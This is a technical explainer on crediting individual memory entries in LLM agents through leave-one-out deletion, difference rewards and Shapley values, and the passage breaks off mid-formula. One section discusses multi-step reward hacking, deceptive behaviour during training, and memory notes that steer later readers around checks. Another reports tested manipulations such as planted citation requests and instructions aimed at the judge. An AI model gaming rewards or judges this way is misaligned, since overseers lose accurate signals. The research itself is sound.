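# Crediting Individual Memory Entries for an AI Agent's Later Success

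## Memory entries, later tasks and the problem of credit

An AI agent with long-term memory is a program, built around a large language model, that writes notes in one session (a bounded stretch of interaction) and reads them in later ones. A language model alone keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, and within a conversation it can use only the text that fits into its context window, the stretch of text it takes as input. Developers therefore attach a memory store, a collection of separate text entries that the agent can add to, change and search. Only this store carries over from one session to the next. A personal assistant might store a user's allergies, and a coding assistant might store commands, known bugs and the reasons for past design decisions.

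### Writer, retriever, reader

*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a report on a memory model from the Chinese company Tencent, divides a memory system into a writer, a retriever and a reader. The writer is the model, or the part of the agent, that decides what to store. It takes in a piece of the current interaction (about ten conversational turns in the report's set-up) and related existing entries, then changes the store. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual operations as inserting a new entry, updating an old one and deleting one. When a new task arrives later, the retriever searches the store and passes the few entries that seem relevant to the reader, which does the task with those entries in its context. The reader may or may not be the same model as the writer.

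The later task then produces a score, which for coding might be whether the tests pass. For question answering, Fei and colleagues use another model as a judge to compare the reader's answer with a reference answer. They freeze both the reader and the judge while the writer trains. Otherwise the score could rise because the reader had improved, even though the memory store had not.

The writer can store too little or too much. If it leaves out a fact, no later stage can recover it, however good the reader is. Storing everything raises costs and fills the search results with clutter. For some years, developers used hand-written rules and long prompts to control what was stored. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a shift from these methods towards reinforcement learning, in which the writer learns from the scores of later tasks.

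### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions that change the state of an environment, and it receives a numerical reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the goal as finding a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of rewards. For a memory writer, the state is the current store plus the new piece of interaction, the actions are the writes, and the reward comes from tasks that may be many sessions away.

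Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters of the policy directly. The model makes an attempt and collects a total reward *R*. The algorithm subtracts a baseline *b*, roughly the reward one would have expected anyway, and makes the actions of that attempt more probable if the difference is positive and less probable if it is negative. In symbols, with π the policy, θ its parameters and *a* the action taken in state *s*, the basic update follows

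$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,(R-b)\Big].$$

The thing to notice is that *R* − *b* carries no index *t*. Every action in the attempt gets the same multiplier.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a policy gradient method that takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same prompt. Earlier methods trained a second network to predict the expected reward; GRPO simply compares each attempt with its siblings:

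$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Four attempts with scores 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the two successes get +1 and the two failures get −1. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model becomes more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. If all four attempts score the same, no score differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

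None of this identifies which action in a successful attempt caused the success. Working out how to distribute credit for a success among the many decisions that came before it is known as the credit assignment problem, which Pignatelli and colleagues trace to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. Delay makes the problem harder, and so does luck, because a good result may have nothing to do with the decisions that preceded it.

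### One score for dozens of writes

The simplest way to train a writer is with an outcome reward, which gives every earlier write the same score based on the later task. Fei and colleagues explain why this works poorly for memory. A write in an early session may matter only when a much later question concerns it, so most writes get no direct evidence of their value. An irrelevant write gets the same reward as a useful one in the same run, and a correct write gets the same penalty as a bad deletion. The writes also depend on one another because each changes the store that later writes build on, so two attempts that begin alike soon have different stores. Yan and colleagues focus mainly on this complication.

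In the experiments in *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a training episode covers about 22 turns of conversation and contains on average 37 memory decisions, of which about 30 are decisions to store nothing. One exam at the end of the episode scores them all. In nearly half of the groups of attempts, every attempt got the same exam score, so those groups gave GRPO no gradient.

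They also offer an estimate of how fast the signal for a single write fades as writes accumulate. Suppose that a run contains *K* writes and that the final score is a plain sum,

$$R = c_0 + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_K,$$

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is the contribution of write *i*. Suppose further that every contribution has the same variance σ² and that no two of them correlate. The update multiplies write *i* by *R* − *b*, but only *c<sub>i</sub>* in that sum has anything to do with write *i*. The other terms are noise as far as this write is concerned. Variances of uncorrelated terms add, so with a fixed baseline the variance of *R* − *b* is *K*σ², and the signal-to-noise ratio for one write is

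$$\text{SNR}_i = \frac{|\mathbb{E}[c_i]|}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(R-b)}} = \frac{|\mathbb{E}[c_i]|}{\sigma\sqrt{K}} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

With 37 decisions, the ratio is about a sixth of what it would be with one. The number of runs needed for a given precision grows with the inverse square of the ratio, so 37 decisions require 37 times as many runs as one.

Jia and colleagues call this a dimensional estimate, so it is only rough. It also depends on the assumption that the contributions are uncorrelated. If they all rose and fell together, the variance would grow as *K*² and the ratio would fall as 1/*K*. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) gives a steeper back-of-envelope figure. Over 100 turns with a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single turn, where the square-root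 rule would make it 10 times worse. Some of the gap may come from a difference in units, because Zhang's argument uses the variance of the gradient, and a hundredfold variance is a tenfold standard deviation.

The training results agree with this, at least in direction. Jia and colleagues tested their writer on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long, multi-session conversations. Before reinforcement learning, the reader answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly from the writer's store. After GRPO on the outcome reward alone, it answered 63.4 percent correctly, a gain not much larger than the spread between repeated training runs.

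The natural response is entry-level credit, which gives each entry a separate score meant to measure its contribution to the later outcome. Computing such a score is less straightforward than it sounds.

### Three entries and eight subsets

Take a coding assistant that works on the same repository over several weeks. In earlier sessions it has stored three entries:

- **a**: the tests fail unless the database mode is set to "local";
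- **b**: set the database mode to "local" before running the tests;
- **c**: the deploy script is in the folder `tools/release`.

Entry b is a paraphrase of a that the assistant wrote in a later session, without noticing that it already had the note. A user now asks the assistant to fix a bug, then test and deploy the fix. To succeed, the reader needs the location of the script and the test setting, and either a or b supplies the setting. In this simplified example, the retriever returns everything in the store, and the reader uses what it gets correctly but has no other way to find out what is missing. The outcome when the store holds exactly the entries in *S* is *v*(*S*), which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

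| Entries in the store | Test setting known | Script location known | Value *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | 0 |
| a | yes | no | 0 |
| b | yes | no | 0 |
| c | no | yes | 0 |
| a, b | yes | no | 0 |
| a, c | yes | yes | 1 |
| b, c | yes | yes | 1 |
| a, b, c | yes | yes | 1 |

Entries a and b are substitutes, because once the store holds one, the other adds nothing. Entry c is a complement to both, because it is worthless alone but decisive when the store also holds a or b. Both relations are common in real stores. A multi-step task nearly always needs several facts at once, and Jia and colleagues found near-duplicates common enough to interfere with their measurements.

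The example also violates the additive assumption behind the square-root estimate. If each entry made a fixed contribution, the value for the empty store would make *c*<sub>0</sub> equal 0, and the values for the stores with only a and only c would make those entries' contributions 0 too. The store with both would then have a value of 0, but the table gives 1. No set of fixed contributions reproduces all eight values, so any method that gives each entry a single score must somehow split what the entries achieve only jointly. Methods differ in how they do this. Leave-one-out credit, for instance, compares the full store with the store minus one entry, while the Shapley value averages an entry's effect over many smaller sets.

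The outcome reward does not divide credit among the entries. When all three are present, the write that created each one receives a reward of 1, and so would the write for an irrelevant fourth entry, such as a note that the user had said good morning.

### Rewards that reach into later sessions

Entry c didn't help with the task the assistant was working on when it wrote the entry. Writing it took a little time and some tokens, and the benefit came weeks later. Planning across sessions means choosing what to write now for its effect on results in later sessions. A useful memory writer does this almost by definition, whether it learned to or follows a rule someone else devised.

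Myopic training is training in which an output earns reward only for its immediate merits, never for its later effects. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, state the contrast in terms of what the algorithm maximises at step *t*. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises

$$r_t + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\big],$$

where *r* is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic optimization sets γ to 0 and keeps only the first term.

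The definition and the formula both concern the reward, not what goes on inside the trained model. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on the safety of short-sighted agents, distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and warns that the first need not produce the second. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of language models, which are trained to predict the next token yet write coherent paragraphs.

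Calling a session the unit of training does not determine whether a memory write is credited for results in later sessions. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess or a chat, at the end of which developers give a reward. The incentivized episode is the span over which an action's consequences affect the updates to the model, so that training can punish the model for ignoring them. Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. Whether training pushes it towards giving depends on the algorithm, even if developers treat each day as a separate episode. Similarly, a memory writer's incentivized episode includes a later session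 only if that session's result affects the update for the earlier write.

Safety researchers care about this because a reward that spans many steps can teach a model strategies that no one intended. Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as a strategy that earns high reward in a way the designers don't want, using at least two steps that succeed only together. In one of their experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote the code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. The measured reward went up while performance on proper, held-out tests stayed low.

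The same thing can happen over a longer period through a memory store. A writer could leave a note about which shortcuts the grader overlooks, or an entry that talks a later reader out of running a slow check. Such an entry may do nothing objectionable in the session that produced it, so a reviewer who read only that session could easily miss it. The myopia essay considers a worse case, deception, which it describes as giving up reward now for more reward later, as when a model behaves well during training in order to act differently afterwards. A training process that never rewards later effects removes one incentive for these behaviors, though a model may still come to plan ahead for other reasons.

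It also removes the incentive to write entry c. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that short-sighted optimization has this kind of drawback in general, because it gives up good strategies that the overseer does not foresee along with the bad ones, and they do not recommend their method for present systems. The drawback is central for memory, because an entry has little value apart from its later use. Their remedy is to have an overseer predict how useful an action will be and to reward the agent according to that prediction. They insist that the overseer must not look at what happened afterward, and in their experiments multi-step reward hacking could return when approval depended on outcomes.

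Entry-level credit rewards single entries rather than a whole history of writes, which seems to be a step towards myopia. But most ways of computing it depend on the result of a later session, so they reward the writer for changing that result. The central question is therefore whether entry-level credit narrows what the writer is rewarded for, or still trains it to plan across sessions, perhaps more efficiently than the outcome reward does.

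## Leave-one-out credit: deleting one entry and repeating the task

To find out what an entry contributed to a success, one can delete it and repeat the task. Let *M* be the memory store and *G*(*M*) the outcome of the later task when the agent has that store. The leave-one-out credit of entry *i* is

$$D_i = G(M) - G(M \setminus \{i\}).$$

With pass-or-fail outcomes, an entry's credit is 1 if the agent succeeds with it and fails without it, and 0 if removing it makes no difference. The credit is −1 if the agent fails with the entry and succeeds without it, which can happen when an outdated note misleads the agent.

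### Difference rewards

Researchers on multi-agent systems used this subtraction long before language models had memory stores. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, considered large collectives of learning programs, such as the routers of a network, whose actions together produce one overall result *G*. The obvious scheme pays every program *G* itself. In a large collective each program then has great difficulty detecting the effect of its own action, which is the trouble that the outcome reward causes for memory writes. They proposed paying program *i*

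$$U_i(z) = G(z) - \Gamma(z_{-i}),$$

where *z* lists the actions of all programs and *z*<sub>−*i*</sub> lists those of all programs except *i*. The subtracted term does not depend on what *i* does. So if *i* changes its action, its own payoff and the overall result change by exactly the same amount, and the program cannot gain at the collective's expense. A well-chosen Γ also cancels much of the variation that the other programs cause.

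One choice of Γ is the overall result with *i*'s action replaced by a fixed one. If the fixed action is a "null" move, this amounts to removing the program. Wolpert and Tumer call the resulting payoff the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as if he had never been born. Jia and colleagues take their definition of an entry's ideal credit from this work and from Agogino and Tumer's *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2008). That paper developed a way to compare rewards on coordination and clarity of signal without running full simulations.

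The gain in signal is easy to see in the additive model behind the square-root estimate, where deleting write *i* removes only its own contribution *c<sub>i</sub>* from the score *R*:

$$R - R^{-i} = c_i, \qquad \text{SNR}_i = \frac{|\mathbb{E}[c_i]|}{\sigma}.$$

The ratio no longer contains the factor 1/√*K*, so for an episode with 37 memory decisions it is about six times better than under the outcome reward. This assumes that the two runs differ only in the deleted write. Random variation in how the reader answers or the judge grades does not cancel between the runs.

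The analogy with a collective is imperfect, though, because one writer produces all the entries in a memory system, and what it writes today depends on what it wrote yesterday. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) defines a version of the payoff for actions that unfold over time. It sets everything the action affected to zero and leaves the rest of the history unchanged, which avoids simulating how the others would have reacted. Deleting a finished entry is a similar shortcut. It tests the presence counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the entry been absent when the reader needed it. The action counterfactual is what would have happened had the writer never made the entry, with everything after it run again. Had entry a never existed, for example, the coding assistant might have hit the failing tests once more and recorded the setting then. Jia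 and colleagues replayed a sample of episodes and found that the two quantities correlate but are not equal.

### Deleting from the store, masking in the context

"Removing an entry" can mean two operations. One deletes the entry from the store, reruns the search and has the reader answer from the new results. The other keeps the original search results and blanks out the entry in the context the reader already received.

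Suppose the coding assistant's retriever returns only the two best matches, a (the tests need the database mode "local") and c (the location of the deploy script). Entry b, the paraphrase of a, ranks third. Deleting a from the store moves b into its place, so the task still succeeds and a gets a credit of 0. Masking a in the fixed context leaves the reader with only c, so the task fails and a gets a credit of 1. Both results are correct, because the reader relied on a even though the agent could have succeeded without it.

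Deleting an entry and searching again, as Jia and colleagues do, is more relevant for rewarding a writer, because the writer controls the store and not one particular context. Masking is better for testing whether a model uses what it retrieves. *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (2026) applies a strict form of masking to video models. The experiment changes only the content the model reads from memory and keeps the query, the selected memory locations and the rest of the model fixed. It then measures how much of the benefit of memory remains; if most of it remains, the specific content mattered little.

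Duplicates are a problem for masking too, since the context may contain two copies of a fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measures how often this happens in long documents that state the same fact in several places, for example in the text and again in a chart. It first masks the single region that a benchmark labels as the source, then masks every place where the fact appears. Of the answers that were correct with nothing masked, 40 to 55 percent stayed correct under the first mask but were wrong under the second. Masking only the labelled region would have made all of these answers look independent of the fact.

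### Substitutes and joint necessity

In the three-entry example, the full store still succeeds after losing a alone or b alone, but fails after losing c. The credits are therefore

$$D_a = 1-1 = 0, \qquad D_b = 1-1 = 0, \qquad D_c = 1-0 = 1.$$

These add up to 1, the value of the whole store, only by coincidence, so the sum doesn't show that the division is reasonable. In the table below, only the number of duplicates changes, and c′ is a copy of c.

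| Store | Value *v* | Credit of a | Credit of b | Credit of c | Credit of c′ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – | 2 |
| a, b, c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| a, b, c, c′ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent succeeds every time, and the credits sum to 2, 1 and 0.

In the last row, every entry has a substitute, so every entry gets zero credit. Either a or b can be deleted safely, but not both. A clean-up routine that computed all the credits first and then removed every entry with a score of 0 would empty a working store. Zero is also an unfair reward for writing a, which was useful at the time and lost its credit only because the assistant later wrote b, which repeats it.

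The row with a and c has the opposite defect. Both entries are necessary, so each gets full credit, and the writer receives 2 for a success worth 1. With ten jointly necessary entries, it would receive 10. This matters when the reward combines these credits with something else, such as a penalty for each stored entry, because a task that needs many facts then outweighs an equally important task that needs one.

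*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports measurements for cooperating agents rather than memory entries. In a workflow with three roles and no duplicates, the reference credits were 3, 11 and 0, and leave-one-out gave 0, 8 and 0. When every agent has a clone that can do its work, leave-one-out gives them all zero. Averaging each agent's contribution over smaller sets as well, as the Shapley value does, avoids this but takes more computation.

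Deleting every mention of a fact, instead of a single entry, takes less compute and avoids the problem of substitutes. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) does this with agents that kept memory files during 30 hours in a simulated world. One goal was to build as many towers as possible. The world starts with enough blocks for two, but throwing a rock hard enough produces more blocks, and most of the agents discovered this. The experimenters erased every mention of the technique from one agent's files and compared the edited agent with the original over five one-hour runs on each of four goals. The average number of towers fell from six to two, and the scores on the other goals did not change. This result is convincing evidence that the agent used the written knowledge. But the method gives one score to a fact that may be spread over a dozen notes, so someone still has to decide which of those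 writes to reward.

### Cost and noise

With *n* entries, leave-one-out needs *n* + 1 runs of the task, one with the full store and one for each deletion. That is far fewer than the 2<sup>*n*</sup> runs needed to test every subset, but still a lot when the store has hundreds of entries and each run is a long coding session.

A single run per deletion may not be enough, either. Models vary in their answers and judges make mistakes, so a small effect can disappear in the noise. Jia and colleagues calculate how many repeats a test needs. If the noise has an error rate ε and deleting the entry raises the rate of wrong answers by δ, then

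$$n \ge \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\delta^2}.$$

The two *z* values set how sure one wants to be. For a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 5 percent chance of missing a real effect, both are 1.645. On LoCoMo's own questions, the reader answered 1.3 percent wrongly with all the evidence in place and 5.2 percent after losing the conversational turn that held the answer, an effect of only 0.039. With judging noise of 5 percent,

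$$n \ge \frac{3.29^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.039^2} \approx 340.$$

Estimating the credit for one entry therefore takes about 340 repeats, and a store has many entries. The formula also treats the error rate before deletion as known, and more repeats are needed if that rate must be estimated too. The effect is small mainly because people repeat themselves in conversation, so when one statement is deleted, a similar one usually takes its place. These substitutes bias the credit towards zero and increase the number of repeats needed to measure the effect that remains.

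Many entries don't need to be tested. If the reader and the writer see the store only through logged searches, an entry that no search returned never entered either one's context. Deleting it would leave every context exactly the same, so its credit must be 0. This applied to 74.6 percent of entries in Jia and colleagues' experiments on LoCoMo. When they deleted all of these entries as a check, accuracy changed by 0.1 points, which they attributed to variation on the model provider's side.

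The argument is sound, but the zero depends on which questions the exam included. If none of them asked about the user's allergy, the entry that records it gets 0, just like a note that the user said good morning. A different exam could give the two entries different scores.

### One deletion per question

Jia and colleagues deal with the noise by changing the questions. If each question has exactly one source, deleting that source should change the answer nearly every time, so a single repeat is enough.

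At the end of each training session, a language model picks out facts from the conversation and writes a probe question about each. Every probe has an anchor, the one conversational turn that should contain the answer. It must then pass three gates:

| Gate | What the reader sees | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Closed book | none of the conversation | it fails or declines to answer |
| Source | only the anchor turn | it answers correctly |
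| Uniqueness | everything except the anchor turn | it fails or declines to answer |

Between 51 and 59 percent of candidates pass. In a re-test, removing the anchor turn led to wrong answers on 98.7 percent of the surviving probes, compared with 71.5 percent of probes that had passed only one gate. Questions that combine facts from several places pass least often, at 33 percent, which is unsurprising because each probe must depend on a single turn.

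Training proceeds one session at a time. The system makes eight copies of the current store, and the writer, a model with 8 billion parameters, manages each copy separately through the same session. For each turn it can write a new entry, merge the information into an existing entry as a further version, or store nothing. It cannot delete. All eight stores then face the same exam. The reader retrieves entries, answers, and names the entries it used, and a judge grades the answer. For each probe with a clear anchor, the system deletes the cited entry that came from the anchor turn, searches again and has the reader answer once more. Each entry receives a credit according to what happened:

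| Result for the entry | Credit |
|---|---|
| Not retrieved for any correct answer | 0 |
| Retrieved for a correct answer | 0.3 |
| Retrieved and cited for a correct answer | 0.6 |
| Cited for a correct answer that turns wrong when the entry is deleted | 1.0 |
| Cited for a wrong answer that turns correct when the entry is deleted | −1.0 |

An entry that serves several probes keeps only its highest positive credit, so helping with more probes does not add to its reward. Negative credit counts separately, so good results on other probes cannot mask it. The exact spacing of the tiers had little effect on final accuracy, which was between 77.1 and 77.6 percent with three other sets of weights.

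The gates remove turns from the conversation, but the exam removes entries from the store, where the writer may have recorded the same fact twice. Only 68 percent of the deletions changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and Jia and colleagues attribute most of the other 32 percent to duplicates or near-duplicates. Under these tiers, a cited entry whose deletion leaves the answer correct gets 0.6, where plain leave-one-out would give it 0. In the coding example, a would keep more than half of its credit even though b exists.

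Joint necessity largely disappears because each probe tests a single fact. One question would cover the test setting and another the deploy script. As a result, no probe measures what the two facts achieve together. Only the overall exam score can reflect that, and only if the exam includes questions that require both facts.

The credits do not replace the outcome reward. The reward at step *t* is

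$$r_t = 5R\,\mathbf{1}[t=T] + 3u_t - 1.5\,\text{miss}_t + \lambda\,\tilde{s}_t.$$

Here *R* is the exam score, which is given only at the last step *T*, and *u<sub>t</sub>* is the credit of the entry that the action produced or extended. The penalty miss<sub>*t*</sub> applies when the writer stored nothing on a turn that a failed probe needed. The last term comes from a critic, a smaller model that estimates how useful an action will be from the information available to the writer at the time. The critic is included because most decisions store nothing, which leaves no entry to delete. For each action, GRPO then sums these rewards from that step to the end of the episode and compares the total with the same sum in the other attempts. In the last third of training, the exam score made up 62 percent of this signal, the entry credits 34 percent and the critic less than 2 percent.

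### What deletion added

Training with the outcome reward alone gave 63.4 percent accuracy on the held-out LoCoMo conversations. Adding credit for retrieval and citation, without deleting any entries during training, raised accuracy to 70.2 percent, and the full system reached 77.5 percent. On a second benchmark, LongMemEval, the corresponding accuracies were 66.0, 72.5 and 79.0 percent.

The step from 70.2 to 77.5 is the cleaner comparison, because the two systems differ only in the 1.0 and −1.0 tiers. The first step bundles several changes, among them the critic and the penalty for missed facts. It also isn't free of deletion tests, since the critic had learned from labels that included them. Jia and colleagues ran further controls on the second step:

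| Variant | LoCoMo accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Retrieval and citation credit only | 70.2 |
| Same, rescaled to the size and spread of the full reward | 70.6 |
| 1.0 tier given to randomly chosen cited entries | 70.5 |
| Only the −1.0 tier added | 71.8 |
| Only the 1.0 tier added | 75.9 |
| Full system | 77.5 |

The random assignment is the most informative row. It gives as many top credits as the real system does, but to the wrong entries, and almost all of the gain disappears. The gain therefore comes from knowing which entries were necessary, rather than from a larger or more varied reward.

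The test set has only five conversations, which limits the statistical analysis, but the full system did better on all five. The full system also gives the reader model more text than the outcome-only version does, 2,480 tokens against 1,720. When the experimenters cut its retrieval from ten entries to four, it used 1,090 tokens and still reached 74.9 percent. It also did better when a model from a different family did the answering and judging, scoring 74.8 percent against 61.2 percent for the outcome-only version.

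The extra deletions roughly doubled the cost of the exams, but the total was still moderate. Three complete training runs on LoCoMo used 1.6 million model calls and cost about $1,100. Measuring each credit with 340 repeats would have been too expensive.

The scores on the two benchmarks may overstate how well the method transfers. A writer trained on LoCoMo scored only 58.4 percent on LongMemEval, because the two benchmarks' questions cover different kinds of information. New rules for what each part of the store should hold raised the score to 71.2 percent without any retraining. LoCoMo contains no facts that later become false, and the store keeps every turn verbatim in a separate layer. The writer therefore learned to organise information so that the reader could find it, but did not have to learn what to give up when space is short.

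### The entries the writer learned to make

During training, the share of merges among the writer's actions rose from 3.0 to 14.5 percent, and the number of entries fell from 412 to 198. The trained writer averaged 6.1 versions per entry, compared with 1.4 for the prompted model whose examples it had first learned from. An entry might thus hold everything the user has said about a job search, including both old and new statements. The retriever indexes each version separately, so a match with any version can retrieve the whole entry.

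One explanation is not flattering. When an entry earns credit, every write that contributed a version to it receives the full amount. Merging a trivial remark into a valuable entry therefore pays, whether or not the remark is any use. Jia and colleagues tested this by changing the rule:

| How the writes in an entry share its credit | Accuracy (%) | Versions per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets the full credit | 77.5 | 6.1 |
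| Each gets an equal part | 77.0 | 5.4 |
| Only the cited version gets it | 76.6 | 5.2 |
| Only the last contributor gets it | 75.4 | 3.9 |

Excess credit explains some, but not most, of the merging. Frequent merging is also not enough for good results. A simple rule that merged similar entries produced 5.7 versions per entry but only 66.5 percent accuracy, so the trained writer must have learned something about which facts belong together.

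Leave-one-out credit also seems to reward a writer for having no backup, although these controls do not isolate that incentive. If the writer stores a fact in two entries, deleting one usually changes nothing and the credit stops at 0.6. If it puts both statements into one entry, deleting that entry removes the fact, and the credit is 1.0. In these experiments the incentive was probably harmless or even helpful, since near-duplicates compete for places in the search results. But a second copy is useful in a store where entries can be lost, corrupted or badly indexed, and deleting one entry at a time does not measure that benefit.

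### Attempts to game the credit

A writer could try to manipulate a reward that depends on retrieval and citation by filling its entries with likely search terms or telling the reader to cite them. Jia and colleagues tested five manipulations: copying probe text into entries, planting requests for citation, writing entries as ready-made answers, making entries very long, and inserting instructions aimed at the judge. All five ended between 3.1 and 9.4 points below the version without manipulation.

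The design accounts for much of this. An entry earns positive credit only if the answer is correct, so text that searches often retrieve but that confuses the reader earns no credit. The judge sees only the question, the reference answer and the reader's answer, not the entries. The probes come from the conversation rather than the store, so the writer cannot choose the questions used to test its entries.

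Deletion was also useful for checking the critic. Removing the tenth of entries it rated highest lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 2.1 points for a random tenth and 0.8 for the lowest-rated tenth. The experimenters rejected an earlier critic because deleting the entries it rated highest did less damage than deleting random ones, even though it had passed tests of how well it reproduced its training labels.

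This is reasonable evidence against the crude attacks, but the experimenters devised those attacks themselves, and the LoCoMo training lasted only 214 steps. A stronger writer trained for longer could find manipulations they did not list. The tests also look only for entries that gain credit without helping the reader. They would miss an entry that helps the reader score well in a way the designers would dislike, because such an entry counts as good under the measure in use.

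### Comparisons before storage and across the whole store

*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) runs the same with-and-without comparison before an entry is stored, to decide whether to keep it. In the paper's example, a user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the assistant records that the user is vegetarian. A language model generates three future requests: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where applying it would be a mistake. The assistant answers each request with and without the memory. One model compares the answers without labels showing which used the memory, and another judges whether the memory caused the difference. The system stores the memory if the weighted effects add up to more than zero.

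This comparison starts from an empty store, whereas leave-one-out starts from a full one, so their errors are opposite. On the full coding task, neither a nor c achieves anything alone, so both would get 0 although the task needs both. On a task that requires only the test setting, a and b would each get 1, because each is tested without the other. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid the first problem by inventing requests to suit the candidate entry. The second problem remains, so a store filled this way could collect duplicates.

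On 1,079 candidate memories that users had marked as worth storing or not, the method was right 75.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.2 percent for storing everything. It did better because it rejected some bad memories while keeping 89 percent of the good ones, but it still accepted 182 of the 300 that users did not want. Each decision took at least 14 model calls. Predicting what a memory will do is evidently harder than observing what it did, but it doesn't require waiting for a later session.

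*CounterMem* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) compares actions rather than deleting memory entries one by one, so it yields no leave-one-out credit. When an agent fails, for example by using > instead of ≥ in a database query for people "at least 18", the system restores the earlier state and tries up to four small edits. If one does better, the system stores the correction along with the conditions under which it applies. On later tasks, a trained selector offers the agent one stored correction or none, and learns from whether the task succeeds and at what cost. The results show that an entry's value depends heavily on the situation in which it is retrieved, so any credit for the entry belongs partly to the retriever. With one agent, corrections matched to the right situation raised the average score by 18.5 points. When the experimenters shuffled the same records among situations, the score fell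 by 1.1 points.

At the other extreme, one can remove the whole memory. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports an experiment that stopped agents when their context was replaced and only their saved files carried over, then resumed them under different conditions. Replacing those files with blank ones lowered the success rate by 14.1 points on average, and replacing them with files from another task lowered it by 11.5. The second result shows that text of the right length is not enough.

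*What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds such a switch into training. Its agent operates mobile phone apps and can keep a structured record of which items it has dealt with during a single task. In each GRPO group, only half of the attempts have access to this memory. Successful attempts earn a reward of 1, and attempts with memory receive a small penalty for each step on which they use it. Since all attempts share one baseline, using memory earns more reward on average only when it raises the success rate by more than the penalty. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this method raised the success rate on the AndroidWorld benchmark from 74.8 to 76.6 percent and reduced the share of tasks in which the agent used its memory from 45.7 to 31.9 percent.

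The switch needs no deletions and handles substitutes correctly, because every copy disappears at once. An agent can learn from it when a memory is worth keeping, but not what to put in it. In the coding example, it would assign the store as a whole a value of 1 without dividing that value among a, b and c.

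## Shapley values: averaging an entry's effect over many sets of memories

Leave-one-out tests what an entry adds to an otherwise full store, and ConMem tests what it adds to an empty one. The Shapley value averages over both comparisons and all those with a partly filled store. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 to define what each player in a cooperative game can expect to gain from playing.

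### Six orderings

Suppose that the entries go into an empty store one at a time, in random order, and that each receives as credit the change in value it causes on arrival. The Shapley value of entry *i* is the average of this credit over all *n*! orderings of the *n* entries:

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big].$$

Here *P<sub>i</sub><sup>π</sup>* is the set of entries that come before *i* in the ordering π, and *v* is again the value of a store. The coding assistant's three entries (a and b give the same test setting, c gives the location of the deploy script) have six orderings:

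| Order of arrival | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Entry c tips the task into success whenever at least one copy of the setting is already there, which happens in four orderings. Entry a does so only if c has arrived and b has not. Leave-one-out gave a and b nothing and c a credit of 1. The two methods agree that c matters most, but only the Shapley value registers that a and b were any use. The difference is plainer when the number of duplicates changes (c′ is again a copy of c):

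| Store | Leave-one-out credits | Sum | Shapley values | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | 1, 1 | 2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| a, b, c | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1 |
| a, b, c, c′ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1 |

The second common form of the definition collects orderings that have the same entries before *i*. For a given set *S* there are |*S*|! ways to arrange what comes before *i* and (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ways to arrange what comes after, so

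$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

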